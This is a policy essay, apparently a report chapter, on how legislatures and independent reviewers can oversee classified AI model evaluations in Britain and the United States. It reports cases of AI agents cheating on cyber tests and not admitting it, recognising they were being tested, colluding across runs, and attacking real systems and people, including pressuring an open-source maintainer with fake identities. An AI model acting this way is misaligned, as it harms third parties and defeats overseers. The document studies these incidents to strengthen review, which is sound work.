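The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can see classified material, but it does not oversee the AI Security Institute (AISI). It does oversee GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, so it can ask what the centre contributed to an AI test, but it has no clear right to see the test itself. The ISC maintains that its remit should cover all of the government's security work. Ministers could add AISI to that remit without a new law, as they did with the National Cyber Force in 2020 by writing a letter.

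The Cabinet Office employs the ISC's staff, and the committee has complained of "continued interference" by the department in its office. If the ISC oversaw AISI now, it would rely on staff employed by the department whose evaluator it was checking. The committee wants an independent office, which would probably require legislation.

Britain's National Audit Office also has regular access to classified information. Its auditors could check whether AISI spends enough staff time on elicitation to justify its claims, but they judge value for money, not whether a biology test was sound.

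### The American overseers

In Congress, the Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee oversee NIST, and therefore CAISI. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA. CISA and the Treasury, which share responsibility for the classified tests, answer mainly to other committees. A member of the House science committee could therefore follow a model through CAISI's tests but not through the NSA's decision on whether it is "covered". A few legislators can follow both stages. Senator Ted Budd, who objected when officials stopped CAISI's reports, sits on the Senate's commerce and intelligence committees.

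The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes Congress for inaction. The center, a liberal legal institute, wants Congress to set testing standards and decide who is in charge. It also notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff, so one of the agencies responsible for the tests may have few people left to explain them to overseers.

Inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISI's records, and the NSA has its own inspector general. Inspectors general can also work together, as five did in 2009 when they reviewed the surveillance program that President George W. Bush had begun after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and published an unclassified report alongside the secret one. The president's own offices have no inspector general.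 This gap matters more now that a White House office runs the review framework and CAISI's officials informally report to the White House. A president can also fire inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can review CAISI like any other part of the Commerce Department. The GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. Intelligence agencies can refuse to give it records about their core work, so it would probably see less of the NSA's tests.

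| Overseer | What it covers | Access to secret findings | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | GCHQ, including its cyber security centre | Routine | AISI is not on its list |
| Science and Technology Committee | Government Office for Science | Not routine | AISI is now outside its remit |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | The business department | Not routine | Questions AISI without a formal remit |
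| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Security policy across government | Not routine | Unlikely to examine single tests |
| National Audit Office | AISI's spending | Regular | Judges value for money, not science |
| US intelligence committees | The NSA | Routine | CAISI belongs to other committees |
| Senate commerce and House science committees | CAISI | Case by case | Can't follow a model into the NSA |
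| Commerce Department's inspector general | CAISI | Yes, within the department | No authority over the NSA or White House |
| NSA's inspector general | The NSA | Yes | Much of its work stays classified |
| Government Accountability Office | CAISI, and the NSA in part | Good at CAISI, limited at the NSA | Intelligence agencies can refuse records |

### The Investment Security Unit

Britain has already had this argument about the Investment Security Unit, which the government set up inside its business department in 2021 to screen company takeovers for threats to national security. The unit's staff would use secret intelligence, but the Commons committee that oversees the department had no routine right to see it.

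The House of Lords amended the bill to have the ISC oversee the unit. Julian Lewis, by then the ISC's chair, argued that an exchange of letters would be enough. Even Darren Jones, who chaired the business committee and stood to gain the work, told the Commons that the ISC had clearance and powers that no other committee had, including his own. Ministers insisted on the business committee anyway. Lewis said there was "fat chance" that its members and staff would be cleared and given secure rooms for reading.

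The minister, Amanda Solloway, replied that the committee would get the information it needed, in an exchange published by Julian Lewis.

The two sides then took nearly 13 months to agree on terms, Jones told the Commons (*Investment Security Unit*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). The committee would work mostly in private and look at individual takeovers only after any appeal had ended. It could ask for a confidential explanation of a case, and if that wasn't enough, the chair alone could ask to see more sensitive material. The committee also got specialist staff with security clearance and appointed special advisers.

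A minister first faced questions under the agreement in December 2023, more than two and a half years after the debate. Five months later Parliament dissolved for an election and the agreement lapsed. The Cabinet Office has withdrawn its *Memorandum of Understanding concerning Parliamentary scrutiny* (2023), and no successor seems to have been published. In December 2025 the ISC was still complaining that nobody had explained how a committee without routine access to secrets could carry out this scrutiny.

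The settlement shows that an ordinary committee can get cleared staff and some access without a new law, but its terms would need to change for AISI. Reviewing cases only afterwards makes sense for takeovers, where politicians might otherwise interfere in a legal decision, but a committee that waits too long to review an AI test will be studying an obsolete model. Access should also extend beyond the chair, and the agreement should continue after an election until the new committee replaces it.

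One alternative is the kind of committee the UK government said in June 2026 it would seek in the Commons. It would examine secret spending on nuclear weapons and consider the National Audit Office's reports on that spending. According to the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), the House can create the committee through its own rules, but the Prime Minister would appoint the members.

The other began with a "humble address", a motion by which the Commons orders the government to hand over papers. MPs used one in February to obtain documents about Lord Mandelson. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, told the ISC's chair in November that officials would refer any cuts needed to protect national security or international relations to the committee. MPs could demand AISI's publication rules or its list of tests in the same way, and the ISC could check the cuts. The motion would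 need a majority, which usually requires some support from the governing party.

### A senator without a technician

Access is not much use to an overseer who can't understand the material. After a July 2003 briefing on the Bush administration's surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because the rules stopped him from consulting staff or lawyers, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* exposed the program.

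Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Rockefeller had not objected at the briefings and that senators have plenty of ways to pressure an agency. Roberts had a point about the silence, but pressuring the agency wouldn't have taught Rockefeller how the program worked. A legislator told that a model scored below the classified threshold would have much the same difficulty understanding the test.

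In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart compared Congress's intelligence committees with its other committees. She found that intelligence committee members seldom arrived with expertise in the subject, often left before they had acquired much, and got little reward from voters for their oversight work. Secrecy makes the lack of reward worse, because legislators can't campaign on what they do in closed sessions. They may have more incentive to oversee AI, since voters and companies care about it, but the classified part of that work still wouldn't help them get elected.

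### Wyden's warnings

In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He knew that the NSA was using it to collect records of nearly everyone's phone calls, but he could not say so.

In Pozen's terms, Wyden had made a deep secret shallower, because people now knew there was an interpretation to ask about. *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it, and a judge sided with the government in the newspaper's case. In March 2013 Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong, but the public found out only in June, when Edward Snowden leaked the records.

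Most members of the intelligence committees had supported the program, but Congress as a whole did not know what it was voting on. In 2011 the House committee did not pass on to other members a classified description the administration had prepared for them. This weakens the argument that the system worked and Wyden simply lost the debate. In 2014 an independent federal privacy board with access to the classified information reported that it could not find any terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

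### When cleared inquiries forced change

Oversight by people with clearances has had successes. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed CIA assassination plots and the NSA's interception of Americans' telegrams. Its work led to the permanent intelligence committees and to a 1978 law that required warrants for much national security wiretapping. In 2014, the Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its inquiry into the CIA's torture of prisoners, after its staff had reviewed more than six million pages. Congress restricted interrogation methods by law the following year.

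The Intelligence and Security Committee has changed legislation too. A 2023 bill would have let any senior minister approve the interception of a legislator's messages when the Prime Minister was "unavailable". The committee had heard secret evidence about how often the Prime Minister was unavailable and accepted that there was a problem, but objected that the wording was too loose. Under the final law, the Prime Minister must be "unable" to decide, and at most five ministers, all familiar with the system, can step in. Without the secret evidence, the committee's members could hardly have judged how much flexibility the agencies needed.

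The committee's record on the mistreatment of detainees is mixed. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in America's secret transfers of prisoners, largely because it had seen too few documents. Parliament later strengthened the committee's powers to obtain them. In 2018, after reading about 40,000 documents, the committee reported 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment.

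Outsiders often have to prompt oversight by people with clearance. The BBC exposed false evidence that MI5 had given courts about a neo-Nazi informant. A watchdog later reported that the agency had misled the courts, and in July 2026 the British government promised tighter oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

### Does this only move the trust?

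A skeptic may say that cleared oversight solves nothing, because if the ISC reads AISI's findings, the public still can't see them and has to trust the ISC instead of AISI.

How much a clean verdict is worth depends on whether the overseer would have caught a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an evaluator's report hides a serious flaw, and that the overseer never raises a false alarm. If the overseer would find and disclose the flaw half the time, a clean verdict reduces the chance of a hidden flaw to

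(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the overseer has no technical staff and would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18%, and the skeptic is nearly right. These numbers are invented, but the public can judge some of the factors that determine the real ones, such as who the overseers are, how many files they read and whether they have ever found anything.

Mixed party membership helps because a government's opponents have a reason to look for what it wants to hide. It works less well when both parties want the same thing, as they often do on national security. It can also lead to conflicting accounts. In 2018 Republicans and Democrats on the House intelligence committee published rival memos about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and readers had to work out which memo had left out more.

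An overseer who is required to publish a conclusion cannot hide bad news by saying nothing. The deadline and the minimum contents have to be set in advance, for the same reason as with an evaluator's own summaries.

Members should also have a right to record disagreement publicly, rather than having to hint at it as Wyden did. A rule that let any member publish "I do not think this test supports the official conclusion", without the secret details, would give the public useful information at little risk to security. Members could abuse this right for publicity, but they would have to put their names to the claim, and colleagues who had read the same file could respond.

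Outside technical advisers do most to improve the odds of catching a flaw. They should have no financial ties to the developers or the evaluator, which is difficult because so many experts have worked for one or the other. The committee should at least publish their names and interests. Advisers can help members ask better questions, but they can't replace a full independent review of the tests.

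When a committee meets these conditions, the public still has to trust somebody, but it has more evidence to go on. If a committee meets none of them and says it is "satisfied", the skeptic's objection fully applies.

### Questions for a closed session

The committee should choose the tests it examines, because an evaluator asked for examples will present its best work. The committee should also read the files before the hearing and bring its technical adviser.

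1. May we see the list of every test, including those under code names and those you abandoned?
2. For the tests we have chosen, where do the plan, the full report and the public summary differ?
3. How much time did you spend on elicitation, and what would you have tried with two more weeks?
4. Which result worried your staff most, and did any of them disagree with how you reported it?
5. What did developers, ministers or other agencies ask you to change, and what did you change?
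6. Which tests did you want to run but couldn't, and why?
7. Who acted on your worst finding, and how long did it take?
8. What are you still withholding whose original reason has expired?

Members should put the fourth question to the testers themselves, without their director in the room. If the evaluator refuses to answer any of the questions, the committee should say so publicly.

### The public statement

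The committee should then publish a statement within a few weeks. This invented example contains no dangerous findings:

> AISI tested 19 models between January and June. We chose six and read the full files with our technical adviser, whose name and interests are listed below. The public summary was fair in five cases. In the sixth, it left out a failed safeguard, and AISI has agreed to correct it. Our adviser thought the testers had spent too little time on elicitation in two biology tests. Ministers refused us one document, about intelligence on possible attackers. Seven of us think the remaining secrecy is justified, and two disagree for reasons that follow. The Prime Minister asked for one cut, which we have marked.

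A statement that omits the number of files, or that appears only when the news is good, suggests weak oversight. Oversight also looks weak when a committee keeps learning about problems from newspapers after declaring itself satisfied.

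## Independent review of the quality of the tests

A committee with a technical adviser can find out how long AISI's testers spent on elicitation. To judge whether that was enough, an independent reviewer with security clearance has to read the working records and rerun some of the tests.

### What a reviewer checks

The closest thing to an agreed standard is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance on good practice from NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes. The network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, finished the guidance in July 2026. It wrote the guidance for private evaluators, but a reviewer could reasonably apply it to the members' own tests.

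The guidance covers only tests that software scores automatically. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Much of AISI's work with dangerous models is in these areas. The network plans to look at agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until then, reviewers have to supply much of their own guidance.

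Reviewers should first ask whether the tasks measure the danger the evaluator claims they measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from a description of the threat and designing the test to fit it. A virology quiz, for example, measures knowledge. It is evidence about biological weapons only if lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, and some may instead lack laboratory skill. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state and defend assumptions like this one, which would give reviewers specific claims to challenge. NAAIMES also warns that automation encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

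The guidance on elicitation tells evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they dropped it. It also suggests splitting the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final group while tuning, and a reviewer can check this from the dates in the logs. It is harder to judge from the records whether the testers tried hard enough. The best check is probably for the reviewer to spend a week trying to beat the evaluator's score. If the reviewer raises it from 30% to 50%, the original effort was too weak.

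The tasks may also have been in the model's training data. A gap like the one between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the old and new versions of ExploitBench can be a sign of this.

A model may also have recognized that it was in a test. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any transcript in which a model mentions this, but points out that a model can notice without mentioning it. Recognition is mainly a reason to doubt reassuring results, and is a weaker reason to dismiss bad behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence even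 when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

Grading is easier to check. The reviewer takes a random sample of answers, has experts mark them without seeing the original marks, and compares the two sets of marks. If an AI model did the grading, the evaluator should already have made this comparison and kept the model's logs.

Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model has an ability, so tests establish the minimum a model can do. A failure may only mean that the testers did not elicit the ability well, so the claim "The model cannot do X" is nearly always too strong.

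| Check | Records to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the danger | Description of the threat and the reason for each task | Nobody can explain what a high score predicts |
| Elicitation | Every setting tried, with dates | Scores were still rising when testing stopped |
| Earlier exposure to the tasks | When the tasks were written and who has had them | Much better scores on old tasks than on new ones |
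| Recognition of the test | Transcripts in which the model mentions testing | The evaluator never searched for any |
| Cheating | Full transcripts of successful runs | Only an automated monitor has read them |
| Grading | A random set of answers with their marks | No comparison with human markers |
| Conclusion | Test plan, results and drafts of the summary | The headline covers more than the tests did |

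### Models that cheat

A model that finds the answer to a cyber test online has not shown that it can hack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked had tried this in some of AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from AISI's chart ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often.

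AISI got these figures by having another AI model read all the reasoning and actions in each run. Staff adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating they had found by hand. It can still miss some cheating, so the rates are minimums.

Two simpler methods did not work well. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was not enough either. The models often didn't mention the cheating there, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it could not properly try this method on them.

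AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated to get a result AISI reported. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take AISI's word for it. A reviewer could test the claim in a few days by reading a random sample of the successful runs.

The post also overstates its scope in the subtitle, which refers to cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, when the analysis covers only cyber tests. A reviewer should catch this kind of slip. The post's entry in AISI's list of posts has the narrower wording.

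The post describes one case that deserved more attention than it got, in which AISI accidentally set up an impossible cyber test. The model used the open internet to run code on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, and AISI strengthened its systems. Four days after the post appeared, agents in another AISI cyber test began acting against real people.

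### AISI's incident of July 2026

The test compared an old simulated network with a new one. AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. On the morning of July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions, going back to July 25, in ten of the runs: nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

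In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had limited real effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse.

AISI disclosed this on August 4, a week after the discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It published a 35-page technical report with the statement. By then it had told GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and contacted other people affected. OpenAI also published an account and, CyberScoop reports, promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including requests to let models use the internet.

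AISI was frank about its own part:

- It had given the agents open internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools.
- Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.
- In a number of runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This doesn't explain everything, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.
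- It had not told the agents to leave real people alone.
- It had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

A good reviewer might have caught the internet problem beforehand. AISI already had detailed restrictions on network access in all its other evaluations, and the case it published on July 21 showed what a model could do with an open connection and an impossible task. The network's July guidance also recommends switching off internet access when a test doesn't need it. An outsider with no attachment to the usual practice would probably have asked why the cyber tests were the exception.

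AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, about nine weeks after the discovery, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and the environments they run in. It described these changes as a first phase of work.

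Other evaluators made similar mistakes. On July 29, an OpenAI model went beyond its limits in a test by the private evaluator Irregular, CyberScoop reports. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed another organization's website and impersonated its staff. Carelessness was common across the field, not particular to AISI, which is a reason to have reviewers from outside the field as well.

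### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine what happened after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' methods in enough detail to show what such a review can do. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

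They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which were also a factor in AISI's incident.

OpenAI first planned a two-day review on its premises, which would have been too short. It initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, for a total of six days and about 1,300 transcripts. Each visit substantially changed their understanding. To check whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Any reviewer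 who receives files from the organization under review should run a similar check.

OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation. The seven questions the investigators agreed with it in advance did not cover whether its safeguards had worked, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked, one of which concerns how the main model was trained and used.

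There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They admit that it made mistakes and that they can't be sure they would have noticed if it had lied.

Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one compared the arrangement to a cover-up, while another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return. The second reader is more persuasive because the report states its own limits, so readers can discount its findings accordingly.

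According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and thinks independent researchers should lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, run the models involved and analyze the training data. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have, for safety reviews.

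Even preparing for a review can expose mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

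### Has anyone reviewed AISI?

In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its incident, and that the two were still settling the scope. AISI's list of posts up to October 26 doesn't include the review.

AISI published its own investigation on October 23, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. AISI (2026) and Anthropic each describe the other's work as independent. The two reports are independent of each other, but AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. Both reports concentrated on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and neither reviewed how AISI manages its tests.

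The National Cyber Security Centre knows AISI's new security arrangements well, but it helped to build them, so it shouldn't judge them. METR has the skills, but it depends for access on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models caused the incident. It would need to publish those ties and preferably work alongside a reviewer who has none.

A review of AISI should cover the questions that OpenAI excluded: whether the safeguards were adequate, whether the internal investigation was thorough, and whether the fixes work. AISI also promised to search its past tests for similar behavior, and Anthropic's experience suggests that an outsider should check that search too.

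### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain has long experience of reviewing secret technical tests. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself.

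The government responded by setting up an oversight board, which began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the British telephone companies. GCHQ took a leading role in choosing the evaluation centre's senior staff.

The board split the review in two. Security-cleared auditors from the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, including in its budget, staffing and access to equipment and code. They repeatedly found no major concerns. The National Cyber Security Centre judged the technical work. This division makes sense because accountants can check for interference from headquarters but aren't qualified to judge whether an engineer has overlooked a flaw.

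Each year the board published a verdict on how far the centre's work reduced the risk to national security. The first verdicts were favorable, but each year from 2018 to 2021 the board said it could give only "limited assurance".

The board published specific reasons. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption software, some badly out of date. The centre also had trouble confirming that the code it inspected matched the code running in British networks. An evaluator that tests one version of a model while the developer releases another has the same problem. The board added that the National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, a point in Huawei's favor that a hostile reviewer might have left out.

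The board withheld the details of individual flaws, but published enough for a telephone company or a member of Parliament to see that something was wrong, without showing attackers how to break into a network. The Huawei members did not prevent the unfavorable verdicts, though they may have influenced the wording.

The arrangement had weaknesses. The board did not lower its verdict until 2018, and much of the software was old by then, so the earlier verdicts were probably too generous. The board also could not force Huawei to improve. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but in 2019 the board reported no material progress on the previous year's problems. When the government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, its stated reason was the effect of new American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips.

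A board for AISI could copy the annual verdict and the separate check on independence. It should leave out the developers, who could comment on a draft instead.

### Nuclear laboratories and the JASON group

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have had to use simulations, smaller experiments and inspections to judge whether old warheads still work. Like AI evaluators, they use substitutes for a test that they can't responsibly run.

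The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear parts of warheads and check each other's work. Sandia is responsible for most of the other parts. By law, the heads of all three laboratories must assess the weapons every year. Each must use a "red team", which includes experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The results go to the secretaries of energy and defense, and then to the president and Congress.

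The public sees very little of this review because the assessments are classified. The reviewers also share training, methods and a source of funding, and the University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore for decades, so they may miss the same problems. No other laboratory could check Sandia's work as deeply as Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's.

AISI and CAISI could review each other in this way. They already share methods and have tested models together, but a joint test is not an independent review because both institutes have a stake in the result. It would work better for each institute to examine the records of a test that the other had done alone. Relations between the two governments would have to be good enough to allow this, and they were not in September.

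JASON, a group of scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, is a more independent reviewer. Most of its members are academics, and many hold security clearances. They do much of their work for JASON in the summer, away from their regular jobs. In 2006 they reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads would last. They concluded that most types had a minimum life of more than 100 years, and the government published a summary.

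JASON has also criticized the government, complaining in 2019 that it had given too little priority to research on how plutonium ages. But government sponsors choose the questions JASON answers and control what it can release. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which commissioned a 2009 JASON study of extending the life of warheads, objected that some findings in the unclassified summary looked different without the classified report. Readers without clearance could not tell who was right. In 2019 the Pentagon ended JASON's contract, so the group needed another agency to keep it going. A review body for AI tests should have guaranteed funding for several years and the right to choose some of its own subjects.

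### How many files to read

Reviewers can't read everything. Suppose an evaluator has done 40 evaluations, close to the number CAISI announced in May, and four of them are seriously flawed. A reviewer picks eight at random. The chance that all eight are sound is

C(36, 8) / C(40, 8) ≈ 0.39

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. The reviewer therefore has about a 61% chance of reading at least one flawed evaluation.

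| Files read out of 40 | Chance of reading at least one of the four flawed ones |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 61% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 16 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

The table assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a flaw when a file contains one. If the reviewer recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding a flaw with eight files falls to about 35%. Doubling the share of flaws the reviewer recognizes can raise that chance as much as doubling the number of files.

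Even if all eight sampled files are sound and the reviewer misses nothing, as many as 11 of the 40 evaluations could be flawed, at 95% confidence. The reviewer can honestly report finding no problems in those files, but not that the tests as a whole are sound.

The reviewer should read every evaluation that led to a major decision and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator must not learn in advance which files are in the sample, or it can tidy them. It must also supply a full list of its tests, including those it abandoned, because a sample drawn from an incomplete list can miss the files that matter.

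### Fingerprints of unpublished reports

A reviewer who sees a report months after the testers finished it can use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to check whether anybody has changed it since. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a document. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the string.

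The evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. It finishes the report *m* and generates a long random number *r*.
2. It calculates the fingerprint *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is a public hash function such as SHA-256.
3. It publishes *c* with the date and a number for the test, and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. Later it gives *r* and *m* to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *c*.

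Without the random number, an outsider could guess the verdict by calculating the fingerprints of a few likely ones, such as "no serious concerns", and seeing whether one matched.

An evaluator can also fingerprint the test plan before the model arrives, so that it can later prove it did not change its scoring rules after seeing the results. If it fingerprints each paragraph separately, it can release some and keep others secret, and readers can still check the ones they have. The method costs almost nothing, and neither AISI nor CAISI would need the developers' permission to start.

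An evaluator could abuse fingerprints by writing a flattering report and a damning one, publishing the fingerprints of both, and later releasing whichever report it preferred. Allowing only one numbered fingerprint for each test prevents this, provided that somebody checks the numbers against the full list of tests. The evaluator can also refuse to release the report at all. Even if it does release the report, the fingerprint can't be used to check whether the contents are true.

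### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Other techniques can show that a particular test produced a particular score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, the evaluator supplies its questions, and agreed software runs the test. The environment then outputs the score and a signed statement with fingerprints of the software, the model and the questions.

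Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that hides the test questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the evaluator, which would weaken two of the usual reasons for secrecy. A reviewer could also compare fingerprints to confirm that the tested model was the one later released. The researchers ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open model much smaller than the leading ones.

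In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can break the seal by extracting secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer has if it hosts the test in its own data center. The machine should therefore be somewhere that neither side controls alone.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that this specific model generated the given outputs from the given inputs. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes for a single stretch of text. The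 leading models are far larger, and an agent in a cyber test can produce millions of words and interact with a simulated network, which the proof would also have to cover. For now, the method suits short question-and-answer tests on small models.

Both techniques prove that the test ran as stated, but not that it was a good test. A certificate for ten easy chemistry questions would be as valid as one for a month of expert probing. In July, a certificate for AISI's cyber test would have confirmed that the agents received exactly the instructions AISI had written, even though some of those instructions were wrong.
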